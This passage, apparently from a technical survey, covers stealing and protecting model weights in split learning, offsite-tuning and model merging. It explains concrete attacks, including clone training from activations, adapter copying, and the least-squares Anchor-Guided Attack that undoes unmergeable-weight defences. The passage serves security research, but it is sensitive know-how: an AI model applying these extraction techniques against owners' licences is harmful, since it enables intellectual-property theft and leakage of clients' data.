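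The server can also steal the client's layers. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) showed that an honest-but-curious server that knew only the structure of those layers could recover the client's inputs and build a working copy of the layers.

Fine-tuning makes the server's attack easier because the server usually already has the pre-trained version of the client's layers. In *Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning for Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2025) point out that the server can use that version directly instead of reconstructing the layers. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) considers the same kind of attacker for GPT-2, a small language model. The attacker has either the public weights of the client's layers or a copy of the trained ones, and watches the traffic without changing it.

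Giving the client more layers doesn't always protect its data. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, passes the outputs of its early blocks directly to its late ones. If the client runs several early blocks, it has to send the server the output of each, including the first. According to Wang and colleagues, splitting the network later in its early half therefore increases the risk of leakage. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes attacks in which a dishonest server sends forged gradients that train the client's layers to produce activations the server can easily decode.

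In the basic arrangement, the client has to send the server its labels, which in a hospital would be diagnoses. In the U-shaped version, the client keeps the last layers as well as the first and calculates the loss itself. It has to keep more than the output layer, because Erdoğan and colleagues found that the server could otherwise infer the labels with perfect accuracy. The U-shaped version is worse for the vendor in one respect, because the server has to send the client the output of its middle layers, which reveals far more than the predictions the vendor was trying to block.

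### Weakening the client's layers

Li and colleagues also tested L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights in the client's layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_{i} |w_i|$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes more of these weights towards zero, so the client's layers extract less information from each image and give an attacker a worse starting point. The table shows the results with five layers on the server, against the attack that uses 1,000 training images.

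| $\lambda$ | Victim's accuracy | Clone accuracy | Difference (points) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.71% | 90.23% | 1.48 | 0.0114 |
| 0.00005 | 90.43% | 87.45% | 2.98 | 0.0270 |
| 0.0001 | 88.37% | 82.18% | 6.19 | 0.0239 |
| 0.0002 | 85.00% | 76.45% | 8.55 | 0.0145 |

With the mildest penalty, the clone lost nearly three points and the victim's model just over one. The reconstruction error more than doubled, so the penalty protected the client's images as well, which moving the split couldn't do. Stronger penalties widened the gap between victim and clone but protected the images less, and the strongest lost most of that protection.

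Mild regularisation is probably worth trying, but it doesn't prevent theft. Most people stealing a 90% accurate model would be satisfied with a clone that is 87% accurate. The owner's model relies on the same client layers as the clone, so the owner can't make them much less useful to a thief without also harming its own model. At the strongest setting, the owner's model lost almost seven points of accuracy, and the clone still scored well above the 50% that the attacker could reach alone.

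### Copying a language model's adapter

The 2023 attackers initialized the layers they lacked with random weights. When the base model is public, the owner's only secret is what fine-tuning changed. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with RoBERTa-large, a public language model. In its setup, a provider fine-tunes a private low-rank adapter on another party's text, and that party tries to copy the adapter.

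In a split-training design called SAP, the text's owner runs the first layers and sees the activations that come out of the provider's adapted layers. To copy the adapter, it attaches a new one of the same shape to the public model and trains it until the two sets of activations match:

$$\min_{\hat\theta} \sum_t \left\| g(X_t; \hat\theta) - o_t \right\|^2$$

Here $X_t$ is the batch of text at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the text's owner saw at that step, and $g(X_t; \hat\theta)$ is what the owner would have seen if the provider had used the copied adapter $\hat\theta$.

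With one batch of 32 examples, the attacker made a copy that gave the same answer as the provider's finished model on 99.2% of test sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews. The attacker followed the protocol and sent no extra queries. Using the last 100 training steps instead of one raised agreement by at most 2.5 points across the tasks and designs tested, so a provider gains little by revealing activations less often.

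Two other designs reveal only the raw scores for each possible answer. The text's owner used these scores to build copies that agreed with the provider's model on about 94% of SST-2 sentences, but it had to slip extra public sentences into its batches. This agreement is weak evidence of theft because, on SST-2 and two other tasks, a model that the text's owner trained alone already agreed with the provider's on up to 92.2% of inputs. The theft is clearer on RTE, a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the copies reached 83–93% agreement across the three designs, against at most 72.4% for models trained without the protocol.

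The contrast with the VGG-11 results suggests that the number of withheld layers matters less when the base model is public, as it usually is in a partial merge.

Xie and colleagues propose hiding the entire training step, including the gradients, from the text's owner. Their protocol splits each secret number into two shares that add up to it, and each party holds one. For example, 0.20 could become 3.70 and −3.50. Neither share alone reveals the number, but the parties can calculate with the shares by exchanging further disguised values. At the end, only the provider receives the finished adapter.

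In tests on four tasks, this lost only 0.3 to 1.7 points of accuracy compared with ordinary training. On SST-2, it ran 3.5 times faster than an earlier secure protocol that revealed the scores. Part of the saving comes from the public base model, because multiplying a secret number by a public weight requires no communication. A vendor whose base model is also secret would lose that saving. The protocol assumes that both parties follow the rules and that the third party supplying the random numbers colludes with neither. It protects only training, so if the provider later sells access to the finished model, customers can try to copy it from its answers.

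### Offsite-tuning: adapter, emulator and plug-in

In offsite-tuning, the client can train without a connection to the owner's server. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) introduced the method, which divides a model into two parts. The client trains the adapter, which here means a small set of the model's own layers, usually the first two and the last two, rather than a low-rank add-on. The owner keeps the middle layers.

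The owner compresses the middle layers into an emulator and sends it to the client with the adapter. The client trains the adapter on its own data while the emulator stays fixed, then sends the adapter back. The owner replaces the old layers in the original model with the trained adapter to produce the plug-in model. This works if the emulator is close enough to the real layers for training to update the adapter in roughly the right direction.

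The owner can make the simplest emulator by leaving out layers at regular intervals. For example, OPT-1.3B, a language model with 24 layers, has 20 middle layers. An emulator with eight of them uses the 1st, 3rd, 6th, 9th, 11th, 14th, 17th and 20th. The owner can then train these eight layers to imitate the outputs of all 20.

Xiao and colleagues require three things of the finished models:

- The plug-in model must do better than the original model, or the fine-tuning was pointless.
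- The plug-in model must do better than the emulator with the tuned adapter, or the client could simply keep what it has.
- The plug-in model must do about as well as a model fine-tuned in full.

The second requirement is supposed to protect the owner. In the 2023 experiments with GPT2-XL, the scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, were in the right order:

| Original model | Tuned emulator | Plug-in model | Fully fine-tuned model |
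|---|---|---|---|
| 58.2% | 58.2% | 61.4% | 62.9% |

The requirement was barely met for image models. Across six datasets and two large networks, one of them a version of CLIP, the tuned emulator was always within one percentage point of the plug-in model, so a client had little reason to go back to the owner. Xiao and colleagues suggest that these datasets were so easy that small models could do about as well as large ones.

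### Widening the gap: ScaleOT and GradOT

Later methods try to make the emulator worse without harming the plug-in model. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) first estimates each layer's importance by repeatedly replacing half of the layers with small substitute networks and giving a higher score to the layers that remain in the best-performing combinations. The emulator then uses substitutes for the least important quarter of the model. In the remaining layers, the owner replaces each table of attention weights, which control how information moves between words, with a simpler, low-rank approximation.

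The same team's next method, GradOT, needs no training to build the emulator. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, score each possible change to the weights roughly as follows:

$$\text{score} = \text{change in the gradients} - \lambda \times \text{increase in the loss}$$

They choose the changes with the lowest scores. A good change makes the emulator perform badly but still gives the client's adapter nearly the same gradients as the real model would, so the adapter learns almost the same thing.

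The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of questions for OPT-1.3B. The original model scored 42.5% and the fully fine-tuned model 49.9%.

| Method | Tuned emulator | Plug-in model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning, emulator trained to imitate | 46.6% | 49.0% | 2.4 |
| Offsite-tuning, layers left out only | 43.2% | 46.5% | 3.3 |
| ScaleOT | 46.2% | 49.9% | 3.7 |
| GradOT | 45.0% | 49.8% | 4.8 |

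Both newer methods produce plug-in models that perform about as well as fully fine-tuned ones, but the evidence that they protect the owner's model is weaker. Even with GradOT, the client's tuned emulator beats the owner's original model by 2.5 points on these tasks. The requirement permits this because it compares the emulator only with the plug-in model.

### Does a performance gap protect the withheld layers?

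A performance gap shows that the emulator is a poor substitute as delivered, but not that the client can't improve it. If an owner reversed the sign of every weight in one layer, for example, the emulator would probably do no better than guessing, but a client that worked out what had changed could undo it almost instantly.

In a less artificial example from the published figures, Xiao and colleagues kept 18 of the 28 middle layers of OPT-6.7B and didn't retrain them. Counting the four adapter layers, the client received exact copies of 22 of the model's 32 layers. The tuned emulator averaged 35.6% and the plug-in model 53.0%, a gap of 17.4 points. By the usual test, this emulator is much safer than the retrained one for OPT-1.3B, where the gap was 2.4 points, even though it gives the client those 22 layers.

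The test assumes a cooperative client too. To measure the tuned emulator, researchers train only the adapter and leave the emulator fixed, as the owner intended. A client trying to steal the model could train every layer, use far more data, and add new layers where the owner left some out. ScaleOT's results suggest that such repairs could work. Its substitute networks learn by predicting the next word in public text, without needing the replaced layer's outputs. With a quarter of GPT2-XL's layers replaced and no further compression, the tuned emulator scored 48.5%, against 49.9% for full fine-tuning. A client could try the same repair on an emulator with missing layers, although it might be harder if the owner had removed important ones.

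If the client can also query the plug-in model, it can train its repaired version to imitate that model's answers. *Gecko* (2026), a study of private inference, tested a similar situation by hiding some of the neurons in the first two layers of a network and exposing everything else. The exposed part could no longer make accurate predictions alone, so it would have passed a test based on performance. But with 5,000 queries, an attacker who had the exposed part built a clone about 43 to 44 percentage points more accurate than the clone built by an attacker who had no weights.

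*Gecko* didn't test an emulator, which may give an attacker less information. GradOT, for example, changes the attention weights throughout the middle of the model, although it leaves many of the other weights unchanged. Xiao and colleagues say they haven't fully shown that their method prevents leaks, and they call for research on rebuilding the full model from the emulator and adapter. ScaleOT and GradOT still define the owner's privacy by the performance gap.

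A gap might be a useful warning sign. With SOLID, the model's error before any attack training predicted the quality of the copies fairly well on four models, but Huang and colleagues had to run the attacks to learn this. To test this for offsite-tuning, a researcher would have to give some attackers several emulators with different gaps and let them retrain every layer, with and without queries to the plug-in model. Other attackers would start from an unrelated public model of similar size and get the same data and queries. If the emulators gave the first group no advantage, the owner's layers would be reasonably safe from this kind of theft.

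The client's data needs a similar check. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists offsite-tuning among the defences for private training data, since the hospital never uploads its records. But the hospital does return an adapter trained on those records, and the vendor can subtract the original adapter from it. The result is a task vector for those four layers, which could contain traces of individual patients' records.

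## Releasing weights that do not merge

In offsite-tuning, the vendor keeps most of the model private. Many developers instead publish every weight of a fine-tuned model, to show what it can do or to let others use it. Anyone can then download the model and merge it with their own to gain its skill, even if the licence forbids this.

An owner can alter the weights before release so that the model works normally by itself but fails when merged. Several ways of doing this ruin a naive merge almost completely, but most give little protection against someone who first compares the released weights with the public base model.

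### Gaining a skill without permission

In *Disrupting Model Merging*, Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) call the downloader a free-rider. The free-rider has the owner's released model, the public base model, and its own model, fine-tuned from the same base. They assume that it has too little computing power to train for the skill itself. They count nearly 30,000 merged models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, though many may be legitimate.

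The layers that a participant sends in a partial merge have to merge, so it can use this defense only on a copy that it publishes to outsiders.

Merging works because fine-tuning barely moves the weights, so models from one base stay in the same region of low error. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the query and key weights of a CLIP ViT-B/32 moved when it was fine-tuned on photographs of scenes. The distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) averaged only 0.3 per layer.

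But a network can compute the same function with many different sets of weights, so equivalent low-error regions exist elsewhere in weight space. An owner can move its model to a distant one of these regions without changing any of its answers. A merged model would then lie between the owner's model and the free-rider's, where error is generally high.

### Why averaging fails after a harmless change

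The simplest change of this kind is to reorder the hidden units, the numbers a network calculates between its input and output. Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units:

$$y = c_1\max(0, a_1x) + c_2\max(0, a_2x)$$

The owner swaps the two units, moving each unit's incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $c$ together.

| Model | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for $x=1$ | Output for $x=-1$ |
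|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's original | 3, −1 | 2, 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Free-rider's | 2.8, −1.2 | 2, 1 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Average of the two | 2.9, −1.1 | 2, 1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Owner's, units swapped | −1, 3 | 1, 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Average of swapped and free-rider's | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.7 | 0 |

The swapped model gives the same outputs as the original. But averaging it with the free-rider's model mixes a unit that responds to positive inputs with one that responds to negative inputs. The merged model has two identical units and does not respond to negative inputs.

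For a full layer, the owner uses a permutation matrix $P$, which reorders a list of numbers:

$$W_1' = PW_1, \qquad b_1' = Pb_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2P^\top$$

The function $\sigma$ between the two weight tables acts on each number separately, so reordering before it has the same effect as reordering after it. Since $P^\top P$ leaves everything in place, the output is unchanged:

$$W_2P^\top\sigma(PW_1x + Pb_1) = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)$$

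Transformers, including CLIP's ViT networks and most language models, also have attention layers, which allow more drastic changes. An attention layer uses two weight tables, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to turn each token or image patch into a query and a key. It multiplies queries by keys to score how much each token should draw on the others. With no other function between the two tables, the owner can multiply them by any invertible matrix $R$ and its inverse transpose:

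$$(W_QR)(W_KR^{-\top})^\top = W_QRR^{-1}W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top$$

Suppose the query and key weights are single numbers, 2 and 3, whose product is 6. Multiplying the query weight by 10 and dividing the key weight by 10 leaves the product unchanged, since 20 × 0.3 is also 6. But if a free-rider averages these weights with their own unaltered 2 and 3, the product becomes 11 × 1.65, or about 18. The layer converts the scores to proportions with an exponential function, so tripling them can shift nearly all the attention to one token. The same rescaling works on the value and output tables, which determine what each token passes on.

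Llama models allow fewer choices of $R$ because they rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position before multiplying them. The changes cancel exactly only if $R$ is compatible with those rotations, which rules out most matrices.

### Protecting a finished model

PaRaMS, the defence by Wei and colleagues, combines both changes. It reorders the hidden units to move their weights as far as possible from the base model's, then multiplies the weights in each attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel) by random factors. The merged model fails on both the free-rider's task and the owner's. When Wei and colleagues merged between two and seven models, one of them protected, average accuracy was around 6–7%. With Stable Diffusion, the merged model produced almost nothing but noise.

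Wei and colleagues also tested a free-rider who knows about PaRaMS and tries to put the weights back into the base model's order and scale. On a model trained to read house numbers, this raised the merged accuracy from 7.1% to 80.3%, compared with 84.1% for an unprotected model. Setting a random 10% of the released weights to zero limited the attacker's merged accuracy to 64.4%, but lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by about one point.

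Wang and colleagues designed MergeLock to be harder to reverse. It changes the weights in the attention layers with matrices that mix, reorder and rescale their numbers, and leaves the hidden units unchanged. In an average layer, the query and key weights end up at a distance of 270.3 from the base model's, compared with 20.1 under PaRaMS. The owner can give the secret matrices to authorised users, who can then restore the original weights and merge them.

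In tests by Wang and colleagues, realigning a PaRaMS model removed the protection almost entirely. The merged models averaged 84.9%, against 85.1% without any defence. The equivalent attack on MergeLock reached only 10.9%, but they limited that attack to rotations. A rotation can't undo stretching, so even the best possible rotation couldn't have reversed MergeLock's matrices.

MergeBarrier, by Li and colleagues, protects the attention and the feed-forward layers (the ones with hidden units) differently. In attention, it reverses the queries and keys along the directions that matter most. Reversing every direction would move the weights further, but an attacker could undo that by changing all the signs. In the feed-forward layers, it replaces the function $\sigma$ with a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates $\sigma$ near a chosen point $z_0$:

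$$W\sigma(z) \approx \hat W^0 + \hat W^1(z-z_0) + \hat W^2(z-z_0)^2 + \dots$$

The owner publishes the coefficient tables $\hat W^n$ instead of $W$. The released model therefore has a different structure, needs more computation, and gives only approximately the same answers as the original.

Li and colleagues argue that recovering $W$ is infeasible because it reduces to "learning with errors", a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. This reduction goes the wrong way, since the weights might be recoverable by an easier method. To prove hardness, they would have to show that anyone who could recover the weights could also solve learning with errors. An easier method may well exist, because by the published formula, each coefficient table is $W$ with the weights leaving each hidden unit multiplied by a single number. A free-rider could try to estimate those numbers from the base model.

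MergeGuard is less exact, because it changes what the model computes. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, first fine-tune the model with a penalty on large weights, which is meant to spread the skill over many small ones. They then subtract part of the task vector:

$$\hat\theta = \theta' - \beta\, M\odot(\theta' - \theta_0)$$

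Here $\theta'$ is the model after the first stage, $\theta_0$ is the base model, and $M$ selects important weights outside the most critical layers. Chen and colleagues describe $\beta$ as small but set it to 1, which resets the selected weights to their base values. A weight that was 0.50 in the base model and 0.70 after fine-tuning is 0.50 in the released model.

The two stages are much more effective together. On ViT-L/14, merged accuracy averaged 59.9% with only the first, 73.6% with only the second and 40.3% with both. The protected model itself lost an average of 1.8 points across the eight tasks, and more than four on satellite images and on car models, although the abstract gives the loss as under 1.5%.

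### Training the protection into an adapter

Developers often publish only a low-rank adapter for others to add to the base model. MergeGuard excludes adapters, and the attention trick doesn't work on them. The trick requires the owner to multiply the whole weight matrix, $W_0 + \Delta W$, by $R$, but the adapter contains only the change $\Delta W$, and users supply the unaltered $W_0$.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, testing two adapter versions of each older defence on CLIP ViT-B/32. MergeLock made the model unusable even before merging, reducing its average accuracy from 88.1% to 6.3% or less. PaRaMS left the model usable but gave no real protection.

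Their own method, Trap², uses the fact that merging usually rescales each adapter. Averaging two adapters, for example, halves them both. During training, Trap² rewards the adapter for working at full strength, $s=1$, and penalises it for working at other strengths:

$$J = \mathcal{L}(W_0 + \Delta W) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[w(s)\,\mathcal{L}(W_0 + s\,\Delta W)\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is an average over randomly chosen strengths other than 1. The weighting $w(s) = 1/s$ emphasises weak adapters, whose training signal would otherwise be faint. Minimising $J$ makes the error low at full strength and high at other strengths.

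The free-rider can't get around Trap² by choosing a better merging strength. Jang and colleagues tried strengths from 0.1 upwards in steps of 0.1, including 1.0, and reported results for the one that worked best on validation data. A method that chooses a separate strength for each adapter reached 32.3% with one Trap² adapter among the eight, against 64.8% with none. Trap² doesn't depend on attention, so it also works on ConvNeXt, a different type of image network. The owner has to tune $\lambda$ for each dataset, and each training step takes 1.72 times as long.

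### Results alone and after merging

The table gives one representative task-arithmetic test for each defence. The figures for MergeLock and MergeGuard are averages calculated from the published results.

| Defence | Model and tasks | Accuracy alone, before → after protection | Merged accuracy, without → with protection | Other merging methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | ViT-B/32, house numbers, merged with six other models | 97.5% → 97.5% | 84.1% → 7.1% | Averaging, TIES, AdaMerging, DARE |
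| MergeLock | ViT-B/32, pairs from eight image tasks | Unchanged by design | 85.1% → 5.7% | TIES, AdaMerging |
| MergeBarrier | Llama-2-13B, mathematics, merged with a general assistant | 58.8% → 57.9% | 62.2% → 0.0% | TIES, DARE |
| MergeGuard | ViT-L/14, eight image tasks | 94.1% → 92.4% | 84.5% → 40.3% | Averaging, TIES, AdaMerging |
| Trap², adapters | ViT-B/32, eight adapters merged | 88.1% → 88.1% | 48.3% → 23.1% | TIES, DARE, TSV, CART |
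| Trap², full models | ViT-B/32, eight image tasks | 87.6% → 87.4% | 50.0% → 28.5% | TIES, DARE, TSV, CART |

These rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the networks, tasks and number of merged models differ. MergeLock's figure is also an average over both tasks in each pair, while most of the others are for the protected task only.

The merge used to test Trap² was particularly poor. Without protection, the eight merged adapters scored only about six points above the untuned base model, so there was little improvement to protect. A better test is the larger ViT-L/14 with the most successful merging method. There, the merged adapters scored 74.6% without protection and 39.4% with Trap², compared with 60.6% for the base model. With CART, another merging method, the protected merge scored only two points below the base model.

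Even identical setups have produced very different results. Chen and colleagues report that merges with a PaRaMS-protected ViT-L/14 still averaged 63.4% on eight tasks, which makes MergeGuard look far stronger. With the same network, tasks and merging method, *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* reports 6.1% for PaRaMS and 43.4% for MergeGuard. The two papers' results for unprotected merges agree to within 0.2 points, so the difference probably comes from how each team implemented PaRaMS. The 6.1% figure also fits the original PaRaMS results.

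### Undoing the protection with the base model

The paper by Li and colleagues appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026. In June, *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* introduced the Anchor-Guided Attack, which defeats PaRaMS, MergeLock and, to a lesser extent, MergeBarrier. The attack needs no data or training, and the free-rider doesn't have to know which defence the owner used.

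If an owner multiplies its weights by a secret matrix $R$, the released table is

$$W' = (W_0 + \tau)R = W_0R + \tau R$$

The task vector $\tau$ is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the base weights $W_0$, so $W'$ is almost the same as $W_0R$. The free-rider knows $W_0$ and can look for the matrix $T$ that brings $W'$ as close to it as possible:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \|W'T - W_0\|^2 = (W'^\top W')^{-1}W'^\top W_0$$

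The attacker can approximately undo the scaling by using ordinary least squares to fit each released column to the same column of the base model. Suppose a column of three weights is (2, 1, 2) in the base model and (2.1, 1.0, 1.9) after fine-tuning, and the owner multiplies it by 10 to get (21, 10, 19). The best fit to the base column is 0.0998 times the released one, or about (2.095, 0.998, 1.896). This is much closer to the fine-tuned weights than to the base weights. Multiplying by one number can change the column's length but not its direction, so the fit keeps most of what fine-tuning changed.

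This works only because the table has more rows than columns. In ViT-B/32, one head's query table is 768 by 64, so a 64-by-64 matrix can't turn it into the base model's table exactly. If the free-rider treated all 12 heads as one square table, the fit would normally be perfect and would return the base weights, without any of the owner's skill.

The paper proves that the error in the recovered attention weights is no larger than the task vector. This guarantee is weak because the base model's own weights also satisfy it. The accuracy after merging is much better evidence that the attack recovers the skill.

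MergeLock's elaborate matrices don't help, because the formula gives the same best fit whichever invertible matrix the owner chose. Consistent with this, PaRaMS and MergeLock end up with the same merged accuracy after the attack.

To undo a reordering of hidden units, the free-rider uses cosine similarity to compare each unit's incoming weights with those of every unit in the base model, then finds the best overall matching. In the two-unit example, the base model would show that the positive weight belongs first. The matching recovers the original order exactly as long as the task vector is small compared with the differences between units. Collapse, the attack on secure hardware, uses the same similarity measure.

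The Taylor series that MergeBarrier uses in the feed-forward layers is harder to reverse, so the attack replaces those layers with the base model's and recovers only the attention weight matrices. Li and colleagues had tested an attacker who replaced the feed-forward layers but left the attention matrices scrambled, which helps explain why MergeBarrier looked so secure.

The table shows average accuracy on the protected task before and after the attack. Qwen2-7B is a language model tested on instructions, mathematics and programming.

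| Defence | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 84.6% | 49.1% |
| PaRaMS | 5.5% → 66.4% | 6.1% → 82.7% | 3.1% → 48.9% |
| PaRaMS with some weights set to zero | 5.5% → 65.0% | 5.8% → 82.0% | 3.1% → 47.8% |
| MergeLock | 5.1% → 66.4% | 4.3% → 82.7% | 2.3% → 49.0% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.3% → 60.8% | 7.0% → 80.1% | 15.8% → 47.1% |
| All three combined | 4.2% → 60.7% | – | – |
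| MergeGuard | 34.0% → 50.6% | 43.4% → 63.6% | – |

The paper reports that the attack restores up to 97% of the merged performance of unprotected models, but the paper's tables show almost 99% on ViT-B/32 and over 99% on Qwen2-7B for MergeLock. Combining defences hardly helps, because the attack reverses the attention changes together and discards whatever it can't reverse.

MergeGuard resists the attack better, perhaps because it doesn't hide the weights behind a matrix that the attacker can invert. On ViT-L/14, the merged model after the attack is slightly less accurate on average than the untuned base model, whose average accuracy Chen and colleagues put at 65.1%. But the results vary widely between datasets. On satellite images (EuroSAT), the attack restores accuracy to 90.5%, close to the 93.8% reached without protection.

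The tests don't include Trap². The attack would probably have little effect on it, since Trap² doesn't use a secret matrix either, but an attack designed for Trap² might work better.

### Moving the weights further from the base

The same paper proposes a remedy, Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning (ARF). If the attack works because task vectors are small, the owner can make them larger. During fine-tuning, ARF adds a penalty for each attention table that stays too close to the base model:

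$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\sum_{\theta}\max\left(0,\ \rho\,\|\theta_0\| - \|\theta-\theta_0\|\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, the penalty disappears once the table has moved by 5% of its original size, which is far more than it normally moves. (The published formula has "min" instead of "max", which, read literally, would apply no push until the table had already moved that far.) The owner then applies a secret matrix to the attention tables, as MergeLock does.

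| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, no defence | 67.2% | 84.6% |
| Merged, ARF | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Merged, ARF, after the attack | 27.4% | 29.3% |

ARF only slightly reduces the performance of the owner's model. Used alone, the protected ViT-B/32 models averaged 88.1%, compared with 88.8% for normal fine-tuning. After the attack, the merged models performed far worse than the base model, so a free-rider would do better to leave the protected model out.

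It's less clear why ARF works. Models that have moved further from the base are harder to merge anyway, as Liu and colleagues found with noisy training. The secret matrix may therefore contribute nothing once the attack has run. Merging ARF models without the matrix would show how much of the protection comes from distance alone.

It is more important to test whether ARF can withstand an attack designed for it. ARF protects only the attention tables, so a free-rider could replace those with the base model's and merge the fine-tuned feed-forward layers. The reverse attack, which replaces the feed-forward layers and merges the attention layers, worked on MergeBarrier. The attack on ARF might fail because the feed-forward layers were trained to work with attention tables that had changed a lot, but it would be easy to try.

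### Using the model without merging it

An unmergeable model still has to work for the people who download it, so a free-rider can run it unmodified, in breach of the licence. The free-rider can also run it alongside their own model and send each input to whichever model handles it better. This takes more memory than a merged model but provides the skills of both.

A free-rider can also skip merging and fine-tune the intact protected model on its own task. Published tests of fine-tuning mostly cover free-riders that merge first and then try to repair the result. Li and colleagues found that extra training improved merges with MergeBarrier only slightly. Jang and colleagues found that it brought merges with Trap² to 45.5%, three points above the base model, while unprotected merges reached 56.9%.

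A free-rider can get around the protection by distillation, which means training a fresh copy of the base model on the protected model's answers. This copy has ordinary weights and merges normally. When Wei and colleagues tried this against PaRaMS with some weights set to zero, the merged model reached 82.3%, close to the 84.1% of an unprotected merge. They expect distillation to work against any defence that keeps the released model accurate.

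They still call it impractical, because it needs suitable data and takes more resources than fine-tuning a new model. This objection holds for a free-rider who already has labelled data, but it is weaker for a hospital that has plenty of scans and no diagnoses to label them with.

Owners who can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it with a fingerprint, a secret response that they train into the model. *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to give a fixed reply only when a prompt combines a certain style, such as Shakespearean prose, with a hidden cue in the wording. The owner can then test a suspect service by sending it such prompts, without seeing its weights. In equal merges by task arithmetic, the Shakespearean fingerprint still worked on 97% of test prompts for Mistral-7B, 87% for Llama 3 8B and 95% for Falcon3-7B. When the fingerprinted model made up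 only 30% of the merge, the rates fell to 0%, 0% and 18% with task arithmetic, but were 59%, 78% and 100% with TIES. Further fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left 62–91% of the responses intact, depending on the model and dataset. Only three in 10,000 ordinary prompts caused a false alarm. A fingerprint doesn't stop the merged model from working, and a free-rider who gives the owner's model only a small share of the merge may erase the evidence.
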